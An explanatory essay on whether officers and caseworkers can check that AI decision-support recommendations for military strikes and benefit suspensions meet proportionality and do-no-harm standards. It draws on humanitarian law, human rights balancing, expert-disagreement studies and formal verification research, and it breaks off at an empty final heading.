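# Whether a user can verify that an AI recommendation respects proportionality and avoids harm

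## What is being checked, and by whom

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks actions while a person keeps the formal decision. Armed forces use such systems to propose targets, and an officer decides whether to approve a strike. Public authorities use them to pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent or mistaken, and a caseworker decides whether to stop a payment. International law and codes of AI ethics expect these decisions to be proportionate and to avoid harm. The person may find it hard to tell whether a recommendation meets those standards, because much of the information needed to judge it may not be shown on the screen, and some may not be in the software at all.

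### What the software hands over

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish three jobs that a decision-support system can do. It can indicate, which means filtering information and flagging what seems relevant. It can predict, for example where enemy troops will move. And it can recommend, by nominating targets or presenting a best course of action. A given system may do one of these or all of them. The idea is old, and earlier "expert systems" worked from rules that programmers wrote by hand. The present debate comes from machine learning, in which software derives its patterns from data and can combine many sources at once. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals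 as typical military inputs. (The ICRC, or International Committee of the Red Cross, is the humanitarian organisation that states have charged with protecting people in armed conflict.)

Once somebody has switched it on, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself. Both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can produce a false positive, meaning that they flag a person or object outside the class sought, such as a civilian labelled a combatant. The autonomous weapon then attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the decision-support system puts the civilian on a list, and harm follows only if a user believes the list and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

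The line between the two is not sharp, because the same equipment can fall on either side depending on a setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. The user is also less independent than the formal division of labour suggests. A tool that ranks targets influences which ones the user looks at, so part of the selection happens before the user begins. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question the common view that these systems are benign tools that merely add to human judgement.

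In the ICRC's view, the humans who use a system must comply with the law, not the system itself. An officer is therefore responsible for judging the strike even when the screen never showed the facts needed to do so.

### Two screens

In one hypothetical case, a targeting tool proposes a strike on a building, with a match score of 0.9 and three expected civilian deaths, and an officer must approve or reject the proposal. In another, a benefits tool recommends suspending a household's payments because of a risk score of 87 out of 100, and a caseworker must decide whether to do so.

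| Case | On the user's screen | Not on the user's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Position and aerial image of the building | The age of the data, and who has moved in or out since |
| Strike | Match score: 0.9 | Which traits produced the match, and how many earlier matches at 0.9 proved wrong |
| Strike | Expected civilian deaths: 3 | The range around that figure, and the hour and weapon behind it |
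| Strike | Advice: strike | What the strike would gain, and whether another time, weapon or target would serve |
| Benefits | Name, address and monthly payment | What the household would live on without the payment |
| Benefits | Risk score: 87 | Which records raised the score, and how many earlier households at 87 had done nothing wrong |
| Benefits | Advice: suspend payments | Whether a letter or an interview would settle the matter |

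A user can't tell from either score alone what it measures. The 0.9 might be the estimated chance that the building is an enemy command post, or it might only measure how closely the building resembles others in the training data. The 87 might be a sum of penalty points or a rank among all claimants.

The ICRC recommends that developers build interfaces that let users understand how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight each dataset carries and how current it is, without giving them more information than they can use. It also wants users to be able to challenge the output. These recommendations are preliminary and are not evidence that users have such interfaces now.

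### Three versions of proportionality

"Proportionality and Do No Harm" is a principle in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the text in November 2021 and apply it voluntarily. Under the principle, no process in an AI system's life cycle "shall exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims or objectives". The principle also calls for risk assessment wherever harm to people, their rights, society or the environment is possible, and for measures to prevent that harm.

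UNESCO then explains how an organisation should justify using AI and choosing a particular method. The method should be proportional to a legitimate aim and suited to its context. It must not violate human rights, and it should have rigorous scientific foundations. A human should make the final decision when it is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

This is mostly a standard for choosing and running a system. A benefits agency could justify its risk-scoring method in all those respects and still cut off the wrong household. Another passage of the *Recommendation* applies more closely to individual decisions. It requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. UNESCO leaves international law to define those terms, which it does differently for war and for government in peacetime.

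The wartime version stands in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. Article 51(5)(b) deals with incidental harm, the civilian death, injury or damage that attackers expect as a side effect of striking a lawful target. It prohibits an attack whose expected incidental harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 turns this into duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

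- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid incidental harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect excessive incidental harm, and cancel or suspend one if the excess becomes apparent later;
- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
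- choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one that endangers civilians least.

In the ICRC's study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that state practice has made the ban on disproportionate attacks binding as custom in both civil wars and wars between states.

The rule compares the "expected" harm from a strike with the "anticipated" military advantage. Both are forecasts, so a count of the dead afterwards does not by itself settle whether the decision was lawful. A strike that killed nobody may still have been reckless. The officer's screen shows a forecast of three deaths but no information about the advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much harm is excessive, but none could make the comparison without both forecasts.

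The comparison also presupposes a lawful target. If the building is an ordinary block of flats, attackers may not aim at it at all, and the figure of three deaths is irrelevant. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, attackers must treat a house, a school or another normally civilian building as civilian in case of doubt. The officer has to decide whether a match score of 0.9 leaves doubt in that sense, because the score itself cannot settle it.

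Human rights law uses "proportionality" to mean a more demanding test. German administrative courts developed it in the late nineteenth century to limit police discretion, and European courts now apply it widely. The test has four steps, which the household's case can illustrate.

1. *Legitimate aim.* The authority must pursue a proper purpose. Ending payments to people who do not qualify for them is one.
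2. *Suitability.* The measure must be able to advance that purpose. Suspending this household's payments advances it only if the household does not qualify.
3. *Necessity.* No less burdensome measure would do the job. A letter asking for recent payslips might.
4. *Balance.* The burden must be reasonable in view of the competing interests. Losing the rent money is a different burden from losing a small supplement.

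The Court of Justice of the European Union often merges the last two steps. Either way, the score of 87 is relevant to suitability and little else. Necessity depends on what other measures are available to the agency, and balance depends on how the household lives.

The officer and the caseworker therefore need different checklists. The caseworker's proportionality test includes looking for a gentler measure. In an attack, proportionality forbids only excessive harm, and the search for a gentler measure falls under the separate duty of precautions. An officer who asks only whether three deaths would be excessive has not checked whether the attack meets that duty.

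### Wrongful harm and permitted harm

The law of war does not require attackers to avoid all civilian harm. In the report of an expert meeting, the ICRC explains that incidental civilian harm, though regrettable, can be lawful if the attackers both took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it and did not expect it to be excessive. The *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of experts restated the law for cyber operations, also treats these as separate requirements, since the duty to minimise civilian harm applies whether or not the expected harm is excessive.

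A user who wants to avoid harm therefore has to check that the recommended action causes no wrongful harm and no more permitted harm than necessary.

Suppose the building is a command post, valuable enough that three civilian deaths would not be excessive. Suppose also that the civilians go home at dusk, the command post will still be there, and waiting would not disadvantage the attackers. A strike at noon is then unlawful, even though the judgement about excess was sound. The officer cannot tell this from a screen that shows one option at one hour. The benefits case is similar. Stopping money that the household is entitled to is wrongful harm. If the agency has overpaid and may recover the money, doing so still hurts the household, but recovery in instalments hurts less than a sudden stop.

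### Three claims a user might want verified

A seller who assures a buyer that a tool respects proportionality could mean any of three things, and each needs its own proof.

The *design claim* is that the system contains the constraint. For example, a targeting tool might block every proposal with more than five expected civilian deaths. Anyone with access to the software could confirm that the rule is there. But the rule would allow the three-death strike whether the target was a headquarters or a single lookout, because it caps deaths without comparing them with the military advantage, as the law requires. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality assessments into these systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. The ICRC reports that some states compute their estimates of civilian casualties,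 and that commanders use the result as one source among others. This is compatible with Assaad and Dorsey's doubt, since a casualty estimate provides only one side of the comparison and does not weigh it against the other.

The *case claim* is that this particular recommendation satisfies the constraint. The claim can be true even if the tool has no safeguard, because the building may happen to be a command post with no civilians near it. Careful design does not guarantee that the claim is true, since the tool may be working from last month's data.

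The *practice claim* is that the way the organisation uses the system satisfies the constraint. Suppose the benefits agency suspends every household with a score above 80 and hears objections afterwards. Some of those suspensions would be justified individually, but the practice still fails the necessity step because the agency never tries the letter first. Assaad and Dorsey make a similar argument about the targeting systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. They argue that such systems could in principle pass the formal legal review that the Protocol requires for new weapons, and that the problem is more in how they are used, especially the speed and volume of the targets they generate. The evidence about these systems comes from wartime reporting and leaves many questions unanswered, but the distinction between a lawful design and a lawful practice does not depend on it.

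An officer deciding whether to approve a particular strike needs evidence for the case claim. A developer can supply a certificate or a test report in advance, but these support the design claim at most.

### Who can see what

The *user* is the person or organisation that acts on the recommendation. The ICRC counts as users both the people who work with a system directly and the commanders who order its use. Users have the tool's output and any information from their own sources. For example, an officer may have a separate intelligence report on the building, and a caseworker can telephone the household. A user can also know the purpose of the action. In the strike case, this includes the missing half of the comparison, the military advantage, which is part of a commander's plan and may never have been an input to the tool.

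The *developer* designs, builds or programs the system. Developers can inspect the code, the training data and the test results. They know whether the system's 0.9 is a probability, but they do not know this building or what has happened there since yesterday. They can share some of their knowledge with users. The ICRC recommends that they record the limits of their testing, including whether the system has been tested only in simulation, and make that record available to users.

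The *affected person* bears the consequences without operating the system, and often knows the fact that would correct its output. The household knows that its income jumped in March because of a one-off redundancy payment, but it may not know that a score exists. UNESCO recommends that authorities tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision, give them access to the reasons for decisions that affect their rights, and let them put their case to a member of staff who can correct the result. Through such a procedure, a caseworker can restore the household's payments, though perhaps too late for the rent. The people in the building have no comparable procedure. If they are warned at all, they are told to leave, and the warning gives them no way to dispute the officer's identification of the target.

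An *outside assessor* is a legal reviewer, an auditor or a court. Assessors with enough authority can demand material from both the developer and the user, and so can see more than either. UNESCO supports this by asking for systems that auditors can examine and trace, and it accepts that serious threats to human rights may require organisations to share code or datasets. But assessors usually work before an organisation puts the system into service or after somebody has complained, and the officer has to decide in between. At that moment, there are some facts that none of the four parties can know, such as how many people will be inside the building when the weapon lands.

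## Why proportionality gives no fixed answer to check against

To check a recommendation, the officer and the caseworker need something to compare it with. A building inspector can fail a staircase for being too narrow because the building code sets a minimum width. The law of war has no such figure for civilian deaths. It prohibits attacks that do excessive harm to civilians, and Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, calls the essence of this rule uncontroversial. But no treaty defines "excessive", as Vestner (2024) points out in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*.

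The two sides of the comparison also lack a common unit. Dead and injured people and wrecked houses must be weighed against things like ground gained or an enemy brigade that can no longer receive orders. The US Defense Department acknowledges in its *Law of War Manual* that the question of excess "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis". The ICRC convened experts in 2016 to clarify the rule, and their first sessions dealt with what counts as a military advantage, including whether the safety of the attackers' own troops matters. Vestner judged that the meeting did not achieve much clarity.

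The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I suggests that extensive civilian losses are never acceptable, however great the military advantage. Critics reply that this misreads the treaty, which prohibits "excessive" harm and never mentions "extensive" harm. Even if the ICRC is right, a user would still have to decide how many deaths count as extensive.

### The reasonable military commander

Lawyers judge proportionality by asking whether a reasonable military commander, with the information reasonably available at the time, would have expected excessive civilian harm. Henderson and Reece (2018) call this standard "objective but qualified" in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*.

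The standard is objective because an officer's sincerity is not enough. Suppose an intelligence report on the officer's desk mentions a nursery on the ground floor of the target building, and the officer never opens it. The officer may honestly believe that only three civilians will die, but a reasonable commander would have read the report. The standard is qualified because the reasonable commander is imagined in the officer's position, with the same training, time pressure and sources. If no report existed and a reasonable search would not have revealed the nursery, the officer did not break the rule, even if the strike killed twenty children.

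Defenders of the standard like this combination because it excuses honest mistakes that nobody could have avoided, but not carelessness, and because it can cover situations that a treaty's drafters could not foresee. The ICRC's commentary accepts that the standard leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, which they should use with common sense and in good faith.

That margin makes a recommendation hard to verify. If reasonable commanders could accept anything between no deaths and twenty, a proposal with three expected deaths is within the range, but this shows only that it is not plainly wrong, not that three deaths are acceptable in this case. The standard is also easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. A court can hear evidence about what a reasonable commander would have done, but the officer at the screen is the commander who has to decide, and the standard gives that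 officer little guidance beyond an instruction to judge well.

In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal. It adopted the reasonable commander standard, but wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh lives and military gains differently. It added that commanders from different military traditions would not always agree in close cases, though it expected them to agree in many clear ones.

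### Counting the expected dead

Armed forces have long tried to quantify the civilian side of the comparison, using a procedure they call collateral damage estimation. According to Vestner, the US version has five levels of analysis and combines empirical data, historical observations and probability calculations. It can estimate how many civilians a strike may kill or injure.

As a much simplified example, suppose planners classify the building in the strike case as an office, for which their table gives six people per 1,000 square metres during the day. The weapon would wreck 500 square metres and kill everyone in that area, so the officer's screen shows three deaths. If the planners had classified the same building as a shop, with 20 people per 1,000 square metres, the screen would have shown ten. Neither figure comes from a count of the people in the building. Some American software infers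 the make-up of an area's population from the types of vehicles in it.

The models often omit secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off ammunition in a cellar, and what lawyers call reverberating effects. If the blast cuts power to a water pump, people may fall ill streets away and weeks later. Lawyers disagree about how far along this chain of effects an attacker must look, but an estimate that excludes all of them will be too low whenever they harm people.

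### A number that decides who signs

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value, by contrast, is the highest number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept in a proposed strike without asking a superior. With a cut-off of five, the officer could approve the three-death strike alone. If the planners had classified the building as a shop and expected ten deaths, the officer would have to refer the decision to a superior.

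The United States has used cut-offs as low as zero, which meant that any expected civilian death required senior approval. The cut-off was reportedly thirty for some operations in the Iraq war. In the later campaign against Islamic State, it varied with the type of target and the density of the surrounding area. The Pentagon dropped cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018 because it considered them ineffective.

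Geoffrey Corn, a scholar of the law of war, explains that cut-offs for expected civilian casualties were meant to make commanders refer decisions upwards, and never defined lawful harm. A strike can therefore be unlawful below the cut-off or lawful above it. If a decision-support system puts a green tick beside "within cut-off", the officer learns who may approve the strike, but not whether it is proportionate.

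### Whether the numbers help

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that tools such as casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and risk matrices gradually displace the judgement they were meant to support. Planners translate a complex legal and ethical question into thresholds and statistical models, and humanitarian concerns that don't fit the model get less attention. In her account, AI adds speed and scale to a trend that had already begun. A commander with one hour to review forty proposed targets has ninety seconds for each, which is too little time to do more than read the figure.

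One precedent is the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used during the Vietnam War to score villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Some inputs were subjective and others were manipulated, and the scores did not reflect what was happening in the villages.

Some lawyers regard the proportionality comparison as a last safeguard, which attackers should reach only after they have taken every feasible precaution and still expect some civilian harm. Cut-off values create a further difficulty because they can reverse that order. If planners don't have to consult a superior about a strike expected to kill five civilians, those who expect three deaths have little incentive to look for a time when they would expect none.

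Dorsey presents displacement as a risk and doesn't claim to have measured it. She also accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

In *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, Quist reports a warning from the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen that gut instinct and emotion can short-circuit deliberations about proportionality. An officer who writes only "civilian harm acceptable", with no numbers, also gives a reviewer nothing to examine, but investigators can compare an estimate of "three deaths, six at most" with what happened. If a unit's estimates average three deaths per strike and the real toll averages nine, the records will show the discrepancy.

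Vestner takes the reply further by arguing that software needs explicit parameters, so a state that wants its systems to handle "doubt" or "excessive" must first define those terms. It might decide, for example, that 80 per cent certainty removes doubt about a target. Vestner expects this to shift the legal standard in practice from a reasonable commander's judgement towards statistical certainty, and thinks the law could become more determinate if allied states agreed on common figures. He acknowledges that they might not, because vague rules leave them more freedom. He describes this forecast of states' behaviour as plausible rather than established.

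The two sides are partly discussing different numbers. Events can prove an estimate of deaths wrong, but not a limit on acceptable deaths, because the limit is a decision rather than a forecast. If every NATO member agreed that ten civilian deaths were acceptable for a brigade headquarters, any user could quickly check a proposal against that figure, but the check would not settle whether ten was too many. The case for numbers is therefore good where they describe expected harm and much weaker where they define excess. Dorsey's worry applies in both cases, because a commander can put too much trust in even an accurate estimate.

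### A formula for rights

Human rights law has its own attempt at arithmetic, for the balancing step of its proportionality test. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a "weight formula". In slightly altered notation it reads:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The figures above the line concern the right that the measure restricts, and those below it concern the aim that the measure serves.

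- I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how important it is, in this case, to achieve the aim. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
- A₁ and A₂ are the importance of the right and of the aim in the abstract, apart from the case.
- R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side: 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false.

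If W is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the measure passes. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the choice to the authority.

Suppose the benefits agency has written to the household, received no answer, and run out of gentler measures. Two caseworkers grade the same suspension. Both consider the right and the aim equally important in the abstract, so A₁ and A₂ cancel out, and both treat the facts as certain for now.

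| | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with the household's right to support | Serious (4): the rent is due on Friday | Moderate (2): a hardship loan is available, and the agency repays mistakes within three weeks |
| Importance of stopping the payments | Moderate (2): the sum is small and the agency can recover it later | Serious (4): the case resembles an organised fraud that is draining the fund |
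| Result | 4 / 2 = 2, disproportionate | 2 / 4 = 0.5, proportionate |

Both sets of grades are defensible, and both caseworkers have done the sum correctly. They reach opposite verdicts because one takes the loss of the rent money more seriously and the other the fraud.

The reliability terms give evidence about the tool's accuracy a definite place in the decision. The second caseworker treated the fraud as certain because of a risk score of 87. If that score makes fraud only plausible, R₂ falls to ½ and the result becomes 2 / (4 × ½) = 1, a stalemate. If fraud is merely not evidently false, R₂ is ¼ and the result is 2, so the suspension fails. A caseworker who knows nothing about how often the score is wrong has no basis for choosing R₂.

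Alexy compares his formula to a logical deduction, which guarantees the conclusion only if the premises are true. The formula can be used to check consistency, but not whether the grades themselves are correct. Anyone who accepts the grades must accept the result, and a caseworker who grades the loss of a month's rent as serious for one family and light for another in the same circumstances must explain the difference.

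One of Alexy's own examples also depends on a judgment that his formula does not help to make. A German satirical magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a court ordered it to pay him damages. On Alexy's reading, the Federal Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. It considered "born murderer" a moderate injury at most, so damages for it were disproportionate, but it considered "cripple" a serious injury, so damages for that could stand. The arithmetic is trivial once the court has ruled that the second insult injured the man more than the first.

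In a study of constitutional courts in six democracies, summarised in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, Richard Stacey found that judges keep relying on moral reasoning, even though some models of proportionality try to minimise it to make rulings predictable. The same problem arises in a computational model for military use, which Tomasz Zurek and colleagues published in 2022 and Vestner describes. The model assigns numerical weights to civilian lives and property and to military gains such as captured ground or lower enemy morale, and someone has to choose the weight for morale.

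### How far experts disagree

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experienced people would choose similar weights, even if nobody could write them down in advance. They questioned 289 academic experts in the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 Americans with no special expertise.

Each participant read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and the other on a relatively small airbase. Participants who considered the target legitimate could then permit the attack only if it posed no risk to human life, permit it almost regardless of how many people would die, name a maximum number of civilian casualties, or say they could not give a reasoned answer.

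The experts did well in some respects. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the lay participants, who divided fairly evenly among the three substantive options. Both the academics and the officers also allowed more casualties for the headquarters than for the airbase, as expected under the rule. The lay participants did not systematically distinguish between the two.

But the answers varied widely. In all three groups, and for both targets, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. For the headquarters, the median academic would have accepted up to 125 civilian casualties, and the 25th and 75th percentiles were 450 apart. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles, which cover only the middle fifth of the answers, were 100 apart. The officers' median was 50, and their 25th and 75th percentiles were 183 apart. That gap was roughly 3.7 times their median, about the same as the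 academics' 3.6, so the officers' answers were just as spread out relative to the median.

These medians imply that at least half of the academics who named a figure would have permitted a strike on the headquarters with 80 expected casualties, and that at least half of the officers who named one would have forbidden it.

American academics and officers accepted more casualties than their non-American counterparts and agreed less among themselves. In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the experiment, co-author Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the researchers had hoped experts would supply the missing coefficient linking military value to permitted casualties, but the experts could not.

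The experimenters also varied things that should have made no difference, such as the order of the two targets and whether participants first saw a number. The academics were at least as susceptible to these influences as lay people, while the officers showed no significant bias. This is mildly reassuring about officers, though a questionnaire is a poor test of how they would decide in a command post with forty targets waiting.

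The study's design probably exaggerates the disagreement a user would meet in practice. Participants had to invent a ceiling from a brief description, whereas an officer normally judges one proposal and can ask a legal adviser. People whose ceilings differ by hundreds of deaths may still agree about a strike on a headquarters that is expected to kill three. At least half of the officers who named a figure set their ceiling at 50 or more, so they could have accepted three deaths without coming near it.

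An earlier experiment is closer to a real approval because its participants judged a specific plan. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), gave 331 practising lawyers and legal academics one of sixteen versions of a proposed targeted killing, which combined four levels of importance of the goal with four levels of harm to rights. As expected, the experts rated a plan as more proportionate when the goal was more important and the harm smaller. Their politics also made a large difference. Even after the researchers set aside the two political extremes, the probability of judging an operation proportionate was 90.9 per cent for hawks, 78.1 for centrists and 52.1 for doves.

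Hawks and doves changed their judgments by similar amounts in response to the facts, so the groups seem to have started from different positions. The link with politics is a correlation, since people's politics can't be randomly assigned, but it fits the later experiment. In both studies, experts largely agreed about what makes an attack more or less proportionate but disagreed about the point at which it becomes disproportionate.

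The 2020 experiment appears to have no published replication. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article that builds on it, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes using virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. This may be good advice for training officers, but it is less useful for checking a recommendation because an officer's character is even harder to inspect than the casualty estimate.

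### What a user can still check

People who disagree about where to draw the line can still recognise some errors, most plainly in extreme cases such as an attack on one lookout that is expected to kill 400 civilians. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, limits the war crime of disproportionate attack to cases of this general sort, in which the attacker knows that the harm will be "clearly excessive".

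Courts can also mark out clear cases over time. One study in the Israel Democracy Institute's collection examined a large sample of European Court of Human Rights rulings on the right to a fair trial. It looked for "red lines", minimum protections whose breach will usually lead the court to find a violation, on matters such as evidence obtained by torture and trials in the defendant's absence. The study concluded that rough guidelines do emerge, though the court keeps some discretion. A benefits agency could draw up a similar list from past rulings on suspended payments. Rulings on targeting are much scarcer because few strikes reach a court.

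A second check is whether the recommendation leaves out something the law requires. Additional Protocol I refers to civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, but the officer's screen shows only deaths, so the officer can tell that the assessment is incomplete without deciding how many injuries would be excessive. Similarly, a caseworker can see that nobody has asked what the household would live on.

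Users can also ask which alternatives anyone considered. If the planners considered only a strike at noon, they have not shown that they took the required precautions, whether or not three deaths would be proportionate. An earlier approval is a poor substitute for asking. Fiona de Londras and Jasmin Tregidga, whose study of the EU's 2017 counter-terrorism directive is also in the Israel Democracy Institute's collection, found that the existence of an older provision could be taken as proof that someone had already examined its proportionality. A caseworker who assumes that the agency must have considered gentler measures when it bought the software makes the same mistake.

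Finally, users can compare decisions. Both experiments suggest that experts agree on which way the facts should push a judgement, so a reversal needs an explanation. Suppose a headquarters approves a strike on a small airbase with twenty expected deaths, and a week later rejects a strike on the enemy's main command post with ten. Hawks and doves could both object, unless the cases differ in some other way, for example if the second strike could have waited until the civilians had left. The comparison doesn't show which decision was wrong, and an organisation that is far too permissive every time will pass it.

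In the Israel Democracy Institute's article, Amichai Cohen similarly argues that since experts cannot agree on a number, applying the rule should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards. A careful process can still end in an excessive attack, so this approach checks the process more than the decision itself. It also requires information that a single recommendation doesn't contain. The officer needs the earlier decisions to find an inconsistency, and needs to know what the planners and the software ruled out before the recommendation appeared to find an unexamined alternative.

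## Rules written into the system and tests of its behaviour

Users would have less to check if their software could not recommend a disproportionate action. Some researchers try to ensure this by writing the limits into a program as explicit rules and proving that the program always follows them. Language models and other learned systems contain no such rules to inspect, so researchers give them test cases and count the violations. Proofs and tests both support the design claim, that the system contains the constraint, but an officer or caseworker still needs to know how much this evidence implies about the recommendation on the screen.

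### How a program rules actions out

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, describe a program that chooses between possible actions by means of rules that a person can read. Its designers write down the properties an action ought to have, such as truthfulness or the protection of life, and give each one a priority. They can also mark a property as a strict rule, which no other consideration outweighs. In the benefits case, such a program could work like this:

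1. *List the actions.* A planner, which may be a separate piece of software, proposes three: suspend the payments today, write to the household and wait two weeks, or do nothing.
2. *Turn facts into predicates.* A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of an action. The program fills in a table of possible violations.
3. *Rule out forbidden actions.* It drops every action that breaks a strict rule, provided that at least one other action breaks none.
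4. *Rank the rest.* It compares the remaining actions at the highest priority, then at the next, until one of them has fewer violations than the others.
5. *Report ties.* If two actions are level at every priority, it reports that its rules do not settle the matter, and a person can decide.

| Possible violation | Suspend today | Write and wait | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops payments without notice (strict rule) | Yes | No | No |
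| Leaves the household unable to buy essentials (priority 90) | Yes | No | No |
| Goes on paying money that may not be due (priority 40) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the suspicion unexamined (priority 30) | No | No | Yes |

Suspending the payments breaks the strict rule, so the program rejects that option. Writing a letter and doing nothing tie at priorities 90 and 40, but only doing nothing has a violation at priority 30, so the program recommends the letter. The priority numbers only set an order, so one violation at priority 90 outweighs any number at priority 40.

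A test tries the program on one such table, whereas a proof covers every table it could be given. With four predicates, each action has 16 possible patterns of yes and no, so three actions have 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. A checker can go through them all and confirm that the program never recommends an action that breaks the strict rule when at least one action respects it. Larger systems have too many combinations to list, so checkers derive the result by logic instead.

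Drechsler and Plump wrote their ranking program in C and tried it on five small examples. In one, an attacker asks where somebody is. A true answer endangers a life (priority 100) and a false one breaks truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks the lie higher, even though it has no specific exception for lies that save lives. In another, the program ranks a non-discriminatory action highest despite a minor inconvenience, because non-discrimination is a strict rule. The examples show how the ranking works but are not a proof. For a proof, the paper cites Dennis and colleagues (2016), who showed that a checker can establish that an autonomous system selects the most ethical plan available under a stated policy.

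### Proportionality as a formula

Yes-or-no predicates suit a rule such as "no suspension without notice". They suit the law of war less well, because a strike expected to kill three civilians and one expected to kill 300 would each count as a single violation of "protection of life". Drechsler and Plump mention thresholds and quantitative risk as possible extensions.

In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, proposed a framework that does use quantities. For every possible attack, the system estimates the incidental harm (IH) and the military advantage (MA). It then applies three tests from Additional Protocol I:

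- *Proportionality.* The attack is lawful only if IH / MA does not exceed a threshold, p.
- *Minimisation.* Among the available weapons, times and methods, the system selects the one with the lowest IH / MA.
- *Choice of target.* If two targets offer a similar advantage, the system selects the one whose attack would cause less harm.

Further filters remove weapons that treaties prohibit and attacks that don't serve the commander's goals. The system ranks whatever is left by military advantage.

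Suppose the command post has an advantage of 10 at any hour, the threshold is 0.5, and planners expect three deaths at noon and none in the evening. The noon strike scores 3/10, or 0.3, and passes the proportionality test, but the system selects the evening strike under the minimisation test because it scores 0. A system like this would have offered the officer the evening strike, which was missing from the original screen.

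The logic is easy to follow, but it relies on numbers from learned software and human judgement. In the proposed design, learned software, possibly a neural network, lists the possible attacks and predicts their results. Human annotators first score a set of results for values such as military advantage and civilian life, and a second learned component imitates their scores. The system then averages over the possible results of each attack, so an 80 per cent chance of no deaths and a 20 per cent chance of 15 would appear as three expected deaths. Somebody must still choose p, and experts disagree about it.

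Kwik and colleagues present a position paper and did not build or test anything. They accept that some components, such as one that distinguishes combatants from civilians, may remain very difficult to build, and expect earlier success with narrower tasks such as distinguishing military from civilian aircraft. They propose using statistics to verify the learned components, and formal and legal analysis to verify the legal tests. They add that a decision-support tool might need only the parts that sort targets and estimate harm, in which case the user would apply the legal tests.

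### Checking a benefits letter against the law

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) applies formal logic to the letters in which agencies justify their decisions. The study covers CalFresh, California's version of the American food assistance programme. OpenAI's o1, a language model, translated the eligibility regulations into logical rules and the reasons in each letter into the same vocabulary. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then compared the reasons with the rules. If they cannot all be true together, the stated reasons cannot justify the decision under the encoded law.

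In the worked case, San Diego County wrote to a man who lived alone that it was stopping his benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The encoded limit was $2,082, so the solver accepted the letter. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the stated reason, the solver reported a contradiction and cited the income regulation.

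A repeat of this test used 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each decision was paired with a faulty version that had the opposite outcome. The solver classified about 98 per cent of the 100 versions correctly, and all its mistakes were on student status. It was less accurate at naming the regulation that a faulty version had breached. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly named regulations, its scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

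The demonstration is sound, but it tests an easy kind of error. Most caseworkers would notice a letter saying that a claimant qualifies because his income is too high. Letters that overlook an exemption or rely on an outdated payslip are harder to catch, and the reversed cases do not test for them. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also stress that the solver checks the justification, not the decision. It can therefore reject a bad reason for denying a household that is in fact ineligible, or accept a legally valid reason that rests on a false income figure.

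### What passes through a proof

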